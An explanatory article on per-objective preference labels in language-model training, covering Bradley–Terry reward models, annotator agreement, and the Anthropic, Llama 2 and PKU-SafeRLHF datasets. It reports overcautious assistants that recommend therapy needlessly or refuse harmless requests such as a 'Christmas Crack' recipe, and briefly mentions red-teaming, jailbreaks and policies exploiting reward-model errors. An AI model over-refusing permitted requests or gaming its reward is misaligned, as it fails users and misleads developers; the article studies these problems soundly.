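# Separate preference labels for accuracy, creativity, safety and other criteria in language-model training

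## What a per-objective label records and a single comparison leaves out

A per-objective preference label records how a language model's answer was judged on a single criterion, or objective, such as accuracy, creativity or safety. These labels are a kind of preference data, the recorded judgments developers use to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers people well. Annotators, who may be paid workers, volunteers or other language models, usually compare two candidate responses to the same prompt, called a preference pair. Most datasets keep one overall label per pair, which records which response is better all things considered. A smaller number keep a separate verdict or rating for each objective, so they can record that one response is more accurate but less creative than the other.

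It has never been obvious whether to collect per-objective labels or single comparisons. Kirk, Bean and colleagues surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) and still thought it unclear how to gather feedback on highly subjective preferences. Following a label through training helps show what the choice affects.

### From a label to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. The reward model, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the first model writes many responses, the reward model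 scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but the best known of them, direct preference optimization, starts from the same formula.

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

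P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To fit the reward model, developers show it pairs in which the annotator has already chosen, and minimize the average of this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

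If the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores the chosen response 3 points below, the loss is about 3.05, and training strongly adjusts the scores in the opposite direction. A reward model that always scores the two responses equally has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair.

This loss does not fix the level of the scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. So a comparison can teach a reward model that one response is better than another without teaching it that either is good. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative.

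Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. They do this because the score is a stand-in fitted to a finite set of pairs, and a model that optimizes it too hard can collapse onto a narrow range of text that exploits the reward model's errors. Zhao derives the result of training with this penalty for the idealized case in which one could list every possible response. Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the response's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The odds of the model writing A rather than B therefore change by a factor of e^((r(A) − r(B))/β), which again depends only on the score gap. If the gap is zero, the odds don't change.

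### Four formats for one pair

Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story that explains why the Moon changes shape. Response A correctly explains that we see the Moon's sunlit half from different angles through the month, but its prose is dull. Response B is a charming tale in which the Earth's shadow covers more of the Moon each night. This is a common mistake, since the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases. On a scale from 1 to 5, A deserves a 5 for accuracy and a 1 for creativity, and B deserves the reverse. Both are safe for a child, so each gets a 5 for safety.

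| Format | What an annotator enters for this pair | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall comparison | A, or B, depending on the annotator | The reasons for the choice |
| Comparison per objective | Accuracy: A. Creativity: B. Safety: tie | How large each gap is, and how good either response is |
| Rating per objective | A: 5, 1, 5. B: 1, 5, 5 | How much each objective matters |
| Yes/no flag per objective | A: accurate, not creative, safe. B: not accurate, creative, safe | Differences of degree among responses with the same flag |

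The Bradley–Terry loss can use an overall comparison directly, and comparisons per objective can train a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each objective. Ratings suit a regression reward model, which learns to predict the annotator's number instead of the winner of a pair. Unlike comparisons, ratings record how good each response is, so two responses that are both badly wrong each get a 1. But ratings are harder to give. Zhao points out that an annotator who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may have no trouble picking the safer or more accurate of two. Flags are the quickest to give and suit objectives with something like a threshold, as safety often has.

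The formats also blend. Many annotation forms ask how strongly the annotator prefers a response, on a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers in the early RLHF work with eight steps, as in other projects, reduced the answer to a plain winner before training. Ratings can be reduced in the same way through binarization, which averages the ratings for each response and labels the higher one chosen and the lower one rejected. For the Moon stories, both averages are 11/3, so six informative ratings become a tie.

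### The same pair, two raters, opposite verdicts

Averaging is one form of scalarization, which combines several objective scores into one number, usually by a weighted sum. A rater who gives an overall verdict must be doing something similar, whether or not anyone could write down the weights. In the Moon example, story A leads by 4 points on accuracy, trails by 4 on creativity, and ties on safety.

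Ruth cares mostly about accuracy. Her weights for accuracy, creativity and safety are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and her weighted sum is

0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4) + 0.1 × 0 = 2.8

Ruth's score gap is 2.8, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.94 that she prefers A. Tomas wants a story his daughter will ask for again, so his weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. His score gap is −2.8, which gives a probability of 0.06 that he prefers A.

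If we pool the overall labels of many raters, half like Ruth and half like Tomas, A wins 50% of the comparisons. The score gap that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss is then zero, and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a reward model that scores all responses equally. Fitting the reward model to Ruth's labels alone, or to Tomas's alone, would reduce the loss to 0.22. With β set to 1, training a language model on the pooled labels would leave its odds of producing A rather than B unchanged. Training it for Ruth would shift those odds towards A by a factor of about 16, and training it for Tomas would shift them towards B by the same factor.

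That zero is hard to interpret, because two responses of identical quality would also produce it, as would raters who weigh accuracy and creativity equally and choose at random. In this pool, though, nobody is indifferent, and everybody may agree that A is more accurate and B more creative. The learned gap also depends on the mix of raters. With seven raters like Ruth for every three like Tomas, A would win 68% of the comparisons and the gap would be 0.74, which matches neither Ruth's preference nor Tomas's. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such influences hidden context, because they affect the labels but don't appear in the training data, and shows that standard preference learning aggregates over them using a voting rule, the Borda count.

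A single label from a single rater has a milder form of the same problem. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and picks the one that is cautious about uncertainty over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. Nobody can tell from that choice how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the same rater would pick. A reward model has to infer the reasons from many such choices, and it may infer them wrongly where data are sparse.

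### Disagreeing about the responses, disagreeing about priorities

A third rater, Ines, has the same weights as Ruth, but she believes the story about the Earth's shadow, so she judges B to be more accurate by 3 points.

| Rater | Gap on accuracy | Gap on creativity | Gap on safety | Weights | Weighted sum | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | +2.8 | 0.94 |
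| Tomas | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −2.8 | 0.06 |
| Ines | −3 | −4 | 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −2.8 | 0.06 |

A file of overall labels wouldn't distinguish Tomas from Ines, though they disagree with Ruth for unrelated reasons. Ines disagrees with her about how well the responses do on an objective, and Tomas about how much the objective matters. An astronomy textbook would settle only the disagreement with Ines. A developer who wants to act on a disagreement needs to know which kind it is, because fact-checking and better instructions might fix the first kind, while the second requires deciding whom the model is for.

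*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between what it calls "perception" and "prioritization" in language models that act as judges. In one real case that parallels the Moon stories, nineteen judges compared two responses about a home workout and split 8 to 11 on which was better. All nineteen found response B more specific. Eighteen gave the same answer on insightfulness whichever response came first, and all eighteen found A more insightful. The judges recognized the same differences but weighted them differently. This will not hold for every pair or every criterion. Cao and colleagues also found that when judges picked different winners, they agreed much less about factual accuracy than about harmfulness.

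A separate comparison or rating for each objective immediately shows that Ruth and Ines disagree, because they gave opposite accuracy labels. When people disagree about accuracy, one of them has probably made a mistake, but two people can read the same story carefully and still differ about how creative it is. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) attributes disagreement in language data to poor-quality items, ambiguous wording, uncertainty, and annotators' stable individual biases. A project would want to remove the noise from this disagreement but keep the differences it set out to measure.

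Per-objective labels don't explain the disagreement between Ruth and Tomas, whose labels are identical, because the labels don't record the weights. A developer must either choose the weights (0.8 for accuracy, for example, because this is an encyclopedia) or estimate them from overall choices, which requires a dataset with both kinds of label for the same pairs. The usual method is logistic regression, which here reverses the calculation above. It takes the gaps on each objective and the overall winner for each pair, and finds the weights that make the observed winners most probable. Cao and colleagues do this for each of their judges. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) estimates a separate set of weights for each human reader who compared the output of reasoning and non-reasoning models.

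Information about priorities comes from conflicting pairs, where one response wins on one objective and the other wins on another. A response that wins on every objective wins under any sensible weights. If A had led by 4 points on both accuracy and creativity, for example, Ruth and Tomas would both have a weighted sum of 3.6 and choose A with probability 0.97. A dataset with few conflicting pairs therefore provides little information about weights, however large it is.

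A weighted sum assumes that a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on any other, which may be false even when the weights are well chosen. Under such a sum, a dangerous answer can outscore a safe one by being creative enough. If someone thinks that no amount of creativity excuses a dangerous answer, a weighted sum can match their judgment only if the safety weight is so large that safety decides every comparison in which the responses differ on it.

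### Measuring agreement

Per-objective labels can separate these disagreements only if they are reliable. The usual check is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often two or more people give the same items the same labels. The raw percentage is easy to read but can mislead badly. McHugh recounts that the statistician Jacob Cohen developed his remedy because he worried that annotators who do not know the answer will guess, and that some of their guesses will match.

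Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Each marks 10 as unsafe, but only 4 of these are the same responses. They agree on those 4 and on 84 safe responses, or 88% of the total. Two people who each said "safe" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If the annotators were instead picking the more creative of two stories, and each chose A half the time, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. This difference matters a good deal for safety labels, because one answer is usually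 far more common than the other.

For ratings, plain kappa is too harsh, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighting repairs this by charging each disagreement the square of its distance, 1 in the first case and 16 in the second:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared distance observed) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

Suppose one annotator rates five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another rates them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. They give the same rating to one response in five, the rate expected by chance, so plain kappa is 0. The average squared distance between their ratings is 0.8, compared with 4 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.8. If the second annotator had given 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, plain kappa would still be 0, but weighted kappa would be −1. Weighted kappa is usually better for ratings, but it isn't comparable with a plain kappa from another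 dataset because the two measure different things. Describing values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement is only a convention.

A high weighted kappa also does not show that the annotators were judging the objective in question. Two people can agree closely on "accuracy" because both liked the same response.

### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to influence ratings of separate criteria. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after he asked army officers to rate their soldiers on physique, intellect, leadership and character. The ratings were more strongly correlated than he believed the soldiers' actual qualities could be.

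This could happen with the Moon stories if Ruth enjoys response B, doesn't check the astronomy, and gives the response a 4 for accuracy when it deserved a 1. The recorded accuracy gap would shrink from 4 points to 1. Applying her own weights to the recorded gaps would then give a sum of 0.4, which predicts that she prefers A with probability 0.60 instead of 0.94. In the extreme case, every per-objective label repeats the overall label, so a dataset with five columns of labels holds no more information than a dataset with one.

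The problem also distorts the estimated weights. If Tomas marks whichever story he likes as the accurate one, his accuracy labels will predict his overall choices very well, and a regression will give accuracy a large weight even though his overall preference determined the accuracy labels. The same ambiguity affects a simpler statistic in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the kappa between a person's verdict on one dimension and their overall verdict. A high kappa could mean that the person's judgment on that dimension shaped their overall choice, or the reverse.

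Correlated ratings do not prove a halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things, and a model that gets its facts right may well explain them clearly too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score student essays, therefore treats raw correlations between criteria as mostly a reflection of real ability. It looks instead at whether the residuals, the parts of the scores that a fitted rating model did not predict, are correlated. These correlations also depend on which raters the analysis includes. For the same human raters, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis covered only humans, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it put humans and models on a common scale.

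Some cruder methods do not depend on a rating model. A project can assign each objective to different annotators, so that one person's liking for a response cannot influence its labels on several objectives. It can also count the conflicting pairs, whose labels favour different responses on different objectives. A complete halo effect would leave none. Finding conflicts is weaker evidence against a halo effect than finding none is for one, since an annotator who clicks at random will also produce many. The count is most useful alongside a kappa for each objective, because conflicts that a second annotator reproduces are unlikely to be mistakes.

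## One objective per conversation: Anthropic's 2022 data and Llama 2

The early large datasets that kept objectives apart had only one label per pair, so they can't be used to count the pairs on which objectives conflict. Their developers divided the objectives between conversations, and annotators judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for safety. Each task could have its own instructions, and an annotator's judgment of a pair's helpfulness could not influence a judgment of its safety, or the reverse.

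### Choosing the more helpful response, or the more harmful one

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built HH-RLHF, the best-known of these datasets. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose one of two responses to continue from. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming), for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery. They then chose the *more harmful* response, which counted as the rejected one in training.

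| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The initial assistant, showing the best of several attempts (usually 16) as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants already trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

Nearly all the harmlessness labels therefore compare responses from the weakest assistant, while most of the helpfulness labels compare responses from better ones.

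Anthropic let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. So a helpfulness label in this dataset reflects accuracy only to the extent that the worker noticed whether a response was accurate.

On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If both groups chose each side equally often, that is a kappa of 0.26. Bai and colleagues suspected that these pairs were unusually difficult, since their reward models also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. The 63% figure doesn't separate the two tasks, so it can't be used to tell whether people agreed more about harm than about help.

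### What one reward model learned from both sets

Bai and colleagues mixed the two sets to train a single reward model. To see how the objectives interacted, they trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons.

A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels or only on the harmlessness labels did significantly worse than chance on the other set, so what it had learned was misleading there, not just irrelevant. A model trained only on helpfulness labels presumably favoured full, cooperative answers even when the request was for a plan to rob a bank. One trained only on harmlessness labels would have learned to favour evasive answers, which do badly when somebody wants a recipe.

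Mixing the data largely solved this, especially for large models, whose accuracy depended much less on the exact proportions. The researchers also tried weighting harmlessness comparisons more heavily in the loss. Increasing the weight from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward models may be learning to "first classify the data" and then score each response by the standard for that type of conversation. In another of their experiments, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart using a language model's internal activations and just ten examples of harmful prompts. When it scored one random prompt of each kind, it gave the harmful prompt the higher score 94% of the time with the largest model's activations and 86% of the time with the smallest model's. The same cue was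 available to the reward models, though the experiment doesn't prove that they used it.

Combining unrelated data isn't harmful in itself. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of text summaries to the mixture, large reward models did as well on each kind of data as models that specialized in it. Combining helpfulness and harmlessness data seems to cause problems because the labels reward opposite behaviour.

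The same tension appeared in the assistants. Many early versions gave exaggerated responses to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can probably earn a very good harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that."

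Bai and colleagues partly blamed their own instructions for the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Red-teaming workers always continued from the more harmful response, so their conversations got worse turn by turn. The data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the harm and tries to talk the user out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. For future datasets, they recommended that workers mostly choose the better response, although some workers in early trials had found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful answer. They still expected some of the tension to be real, but their measurements don't separate it from the effect of the collection method.

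*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, replaced human harmlessness labels with AI feedback. Because Anthropic had kept the helpfulness and harmlessness labels separate, it could train the starting assistants for this work on the helpfulness labels alone. It could not have done this if workers had given one overall verdict that weighed harm against help.

### Llama 2's two reward models

In *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its second generation of open language models, Meta also divided conversations by objective, but it trained a separate reward model for each objective. It gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked how much better their choice was on a four-step scale. For the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe answers, on subjects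 such as crime or medical advice, and chose the safer response according to written guidelines.

Annotators also recorded whether each response in a safety pair was safe. Meta used these labels to sort the pairs into three bins and later measured the safety reward model's accuracy on each bin.

| Flags on the pair | Share of the safety data | Accuracy of the safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response safe, rejected response unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
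| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

The reward model was very accurate when the two responses had different safety flags, but only slightly better than chance when the flags matched. Most of what it reliably learned seems to be the distinction between safe and unsafe, which the flags record directly. Finer judgments between responses with the same flag may have been inconsistent or hard to learn.

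In a third of the pairs, the chosen response was unsafe, which a Bradley–Terry loss doesn't capture. Meta therefore added a second term to the loss that trained the model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. With a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model then identified 90.4% of unsafe responses, up from 73.0%. Its accuracy at picking the preferred response rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

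For Llama 2, Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, reasoning that people would also prefer the safer response. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but others may have come from annotators who valued something else more than safety. Without those pairs, the labels contain no direct evidence of a trade-off between safety and other criteria.

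Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons and a similar amount of data from its safety set and public datasets. It trained the safety model on its safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up the other 10%. Meta then tested each model on both objectives.

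| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own objective, but on Meta's tests the safety model trailed by 7 points on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model trailed by less than 2 on safety. The helpfulness gap was widest where annotators had marked the chosen response "significantly better", with the helpfulness model scoring 80.7% and the safety model 64.6%.

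None of these accuracies falls below chance, unlike in Anthropic's experiment, probably because both of Meta's models were trained on some data from the other objective. Meta argued that using two models makes the task easier, because a single model must also learn to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. That is plausible, but these accuracies don't test it, since neither row describes a single model trained on all the data. Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt it, because its largest models performed well when trained on a mixture of both kinds of data.

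Meta's agreement figures also did not separate the objectives. In an evaluation of finished models, three annotators compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. They judged which response was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest", which is close to an overall verdict. Their agreement on Gwet's AC2, another statistic that corrects for chance, was between 0.37 and 0.55.

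### A switch instead of a weighted sum

During reinforcement learning, Meta needed one number for each response. *Llama 2* gives this rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15  
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Suppose someone asks how to clean an oven, and the prompt has no tag. A thorough answer that recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, so its reward is 0.10. If its safety score were 0.20, its reward would be 0.9. Unlike in a weighted sum, helpfulness can't compensate for a safety score below the threshold. Above the threshold, further improvements in safety don't increase the reward.

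On tagged prompts, helpfulness has no influence, so a curt refusal and a careful explanation are compared only on their safety scores. The safety threshold of 0.15 also missed 45% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe.

### The objective changes with the prompt

Both datasets leave the same two combinations empty.

| Type of prompt | Helpfulness label | Harmlessness or safety label |
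|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Yes | No |
| Attempt to provoke harm | No | Yes |

Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door. Response A gives clear instructions, and response B refuses. A safety annotator picks B. Some people would say A is more helpful, which would make this a conflicting pair. Others would say that helping a burglar isn't the kind of help worth rewarding, so B is better on both objectives. The dataset would contain the same entry under either view.

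Every pair in these datasets has only one of the two labels, helpfulness or safety, so nobody can count the pairs where the two conflict or estimate how much helpfulness an annotator would give up for safety.

Anthropic's worse-than-chance result also has two possible explanations. Bai and colleagues take it as evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are anti-correlated objectives. But the type of prompt changed along with the objective, and that alone could explain the result. Annotators who gave only overall verdicts would probably also favor cooperation when somebody wants a recipe and refusal when somebody wants to rob a bank, so a reward model trained on their recipe verdicts could do just as badly on bank robberies. Helpfulness labels on the red-teaming pairs would help to distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic didn't collect any. For the same reason, its data can't show that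 the separate labels taught the reward model anything that overall comparisons of the same responses would not have.

Meta ran both its helpfulness and safety reward models on the safety test set. Some safe responses scored high on safety and low on helpfulness, and some unsafe responses scored low on safety and high on helpfulness. These look like trade-offs within a single response, but the helpfulness scores are a model's predictions, and no annotator had judged helpfulness on this kind of prompt.

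The overlap between objective and prompt may also have affected the finished assistants. In one experiment, Meta held about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and gradually added up to 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores improved and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the assistant refused more harmless requests. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Meta observed that the assistant struggled with words that often occur in unsafe text. If safety labels come almost entirely from adversarial prompts, the assistant has few chances to learn that such words can be used harmlessly.

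Pooling the two sets hides the annotator's task from the reward model, unless the model can infer it from the prompt. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call this kind of missing information hidden context. They propose predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. In experiments with chatbots, this detected hidden context and made the resulting models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A wide range of scores can warn developers that something is missing from the data, but it can't recover the missing label.

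### What later projects kept

Later work also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a 70-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and an 8-billion-parameter safety model trained on expert labels for adversarial prompts. DeepSeek also assigned each general query to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset when it trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and only that dataset's reward model scored the response. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on individual responses to 106,000 prompts, each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe", instead of on comparisons. This choice is consistent with Meta's results, in which the safety model was accurate mainly when the two responses had different safety flags.

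To adjust the balance between objectives, researchers need scores on all of them for the same response. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) scores every response with a separate reward model for each objective, so the winner of a pair can differ by objective. *GD²PO* (2026) still uses Anthropic's dataset to evaluate assistants, but its reward models come from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which annotators judged each pair for both helpfulness and safety.

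## Two labels on the same pair: BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

Researchers at Peking University asked annotators to judge each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which neither Anthropic nor Meta had done. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) introduced the first large dataset of this kind. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) used such labels to train an assistant, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) introduced a second dataset with more detailed safety labels. The three papers share a method and several authors, and each compares separate labels with a single overall label.

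### A safety flag, then two rankings

BeaverTails took opening questions from red-teaming conversations, including Anthropic's. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often complies with harmful requests, generated several responses to each question. More than 70 crowdworkers then labelled the responses in two stages.

In the first stage, a worker reads a question and one response and checks them against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The worker flags the response "safe" only if the exchange poses no risk in any category. A dangerous question can therefore have a safe response, such as one that refuses and explains why. Workers gave 333,963 flags, 55% of them "unsafe".

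In the second stage, a worker sees a question with several responses and their flags, and ranks the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so three responses make three pairs and six make fifteen. The full dataset has 361,903 pairs with both labels.

Helpfulness here means how well a response addresses the question, whether or not anyone should answer it. In an example from Ji and colleagues, detailed instructions for making methamphetamine are both helpful and extremely harmful. Under this definition, the clear instructions in the case of the neighbour's lock rank higher on helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher on harmlessness, whereas Anthropic's data left the case open. Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that crowdworkers could struggle with "artificially decoupled" criteria, so they wrote one guide to the harm categories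 and another to the two rankings.

BeaverTails also requires the harmlessness ranking to place a response flagged "safe" above one flagged "unsafe". Workers who think a flag is wrong can report it, and the researchers then check the comparison.

*Safe RLHF* illustrates the labels with a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions that the activity is illegal. Response B goes along with the request.

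| Label | Entry for this pair |
|---|---|
| Safety flags | A: safe. B: unsafe |
| Helpfulness | B wins |
| Harmlessness | A wins |
| Overall label, for comparison | A wins |

A reward model trained on the overall label might learn to favour refusals in general, even for harmless questions. With separate labels, the helpfulness model can learn to favour complete answers to all questions, because a different model scores safety.

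### More categories, and suggestions from GPT-4

PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 harm categories and adds three levels of severity for unsafe responses. Minor harm needs no outside intervention, moderate harm needs the government or a professional agency to intervene, and severe harm needs national or international resources. Language models wrote most of the 44,600 prompts, and three generations of Alpaca wrote the responses.

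The team's earlier annotators had been inconsistent even after extensive training, so GPT-4 suggested and explained labels for PKU-SafeRLHF. Twenty-eight human annotators saw these suggestions when they made the final judgments.

The annotators also gave overall labels, which weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, to the same responses they had judged on each objective. Researchers can therefore estimate how much weight each objective had in the overall choices.

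The helpfulness label in PKU-SafeRLHF combines several criteria, with priorities that the researchers set in advance. The guide tells annotators to put accuracy first, and then to consider how informative and concise a response is and how well it follows instructions. Because the label is a single overall judgment, it can't show that one response was more accurate and the other more informative. The guide also lists some questions as unmarkable, including creative writing where the choice comes down to personal taste. Leaving these out probably raises agreement between annotators, but it also removes most of what the dataset could have recorded about creativity.

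Two published examples suggest that annotators didn't always judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the first, a user whose company faces a lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The warning won on harmlessness, as expected, but it also won on helpfulness. The annotator may have thought a lawyer would be more useful to someone facing a lawsuit, or disapproval of the bribe may have influenced the helpfulness label, which would be a halo effect.

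In the second example, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both responses comply. The more detailed one ranked higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. The two responses have identical safety flags and severity levels, so the conflict appears only in the separate rankings. Two examples can't show how common either pattern is, but anyone with the data can count the conflicting pairs.

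### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues trained two models on these labels. The first, a reward model R, learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

helpfulness loss = −log σ(R(more helpful) − R(less helpful))

The second, which they call a cost model C, gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Its loss uses both the harmlessness comparison and the two safety flags:

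cost loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the flags of the two responses, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The comparison pushes the two scores apart, and the flags push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Suppose the cost model gives the serial-killer refusal a score of −2 and the compliant response a score of 3. The comparison term is −log σ(5), or 0.01. The flag terms are 0.05 for the compliant response and 0.13 for the refusal, so the total is about 0.18. If we add 4 to both scores, the gap is still 5 and the comparison term does not change. But the refusal now scores 2, on the unsafe side of zero, and its flag term rises to 2.13. A plain Bradley–Terry loss would be the same before and after the shift.

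Dai and colleagues show that the flag terms are Bradley–Terry comparisons too. They imagine a borderline response, exactly between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. The probability that a response with cost C is more harmful than this borderline response is then σ(C − 0) = σ(C). The flag records whether the response is more harmful ("unsafe") or less harmful ("safe") than the borderline response. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the formula uses only its cost.

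The flags made a large difference to what the model learned. Without them, a model trained on the harmlessness comparisons from the first round of data predicted the preferred response 69.5% of the time but matched the safety flags only 55.4% of the time. The scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped almost completely, so no other cutoff would have worked well. A likely reason is that comparisons are only between responses to the same prompt, so the same score can mean different things for different prompts. With the flags, the cost model matched 95.6% of the safety labels, and its accuracy on the comparisons rose to 74.5%. Meta's similar addition to the loss for Llama 2 had improved accuracy on comparisons by less than a point.

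In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues checked the zero point by asking annotators to grade the safety of individual responses, with grades of 3 or lower meaning unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, as it should.

Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between the BeaverTails helpfulness model's scores and the safety flags. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward model, by contrast, had done worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, but its training data had no helpfulness labels for red-teaming prompts. BeaverTails consists of such prompts, and helpfulness and safety seem to conflict much less there. This suggests that the difference in prompts explains a good part of Anthropic's result. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the correlation pools scores from different prompts, which are hard to compare.

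### Training with a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. They used the Lagrangian method, a standard way to optimize one quantity while constraining another. At each step, the training algorithm favours responses with a high value of

R − λ × C

and then adjusts the weight λ. If the average cost is above the limit, λ grows and harm counts for more. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

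Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2.5 and the refusal scores 2. With λ at 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 3. The developers don't need to find the right λ in advance, but they need a cost scale on which a limit is meaningful, and the safety flags provide one.

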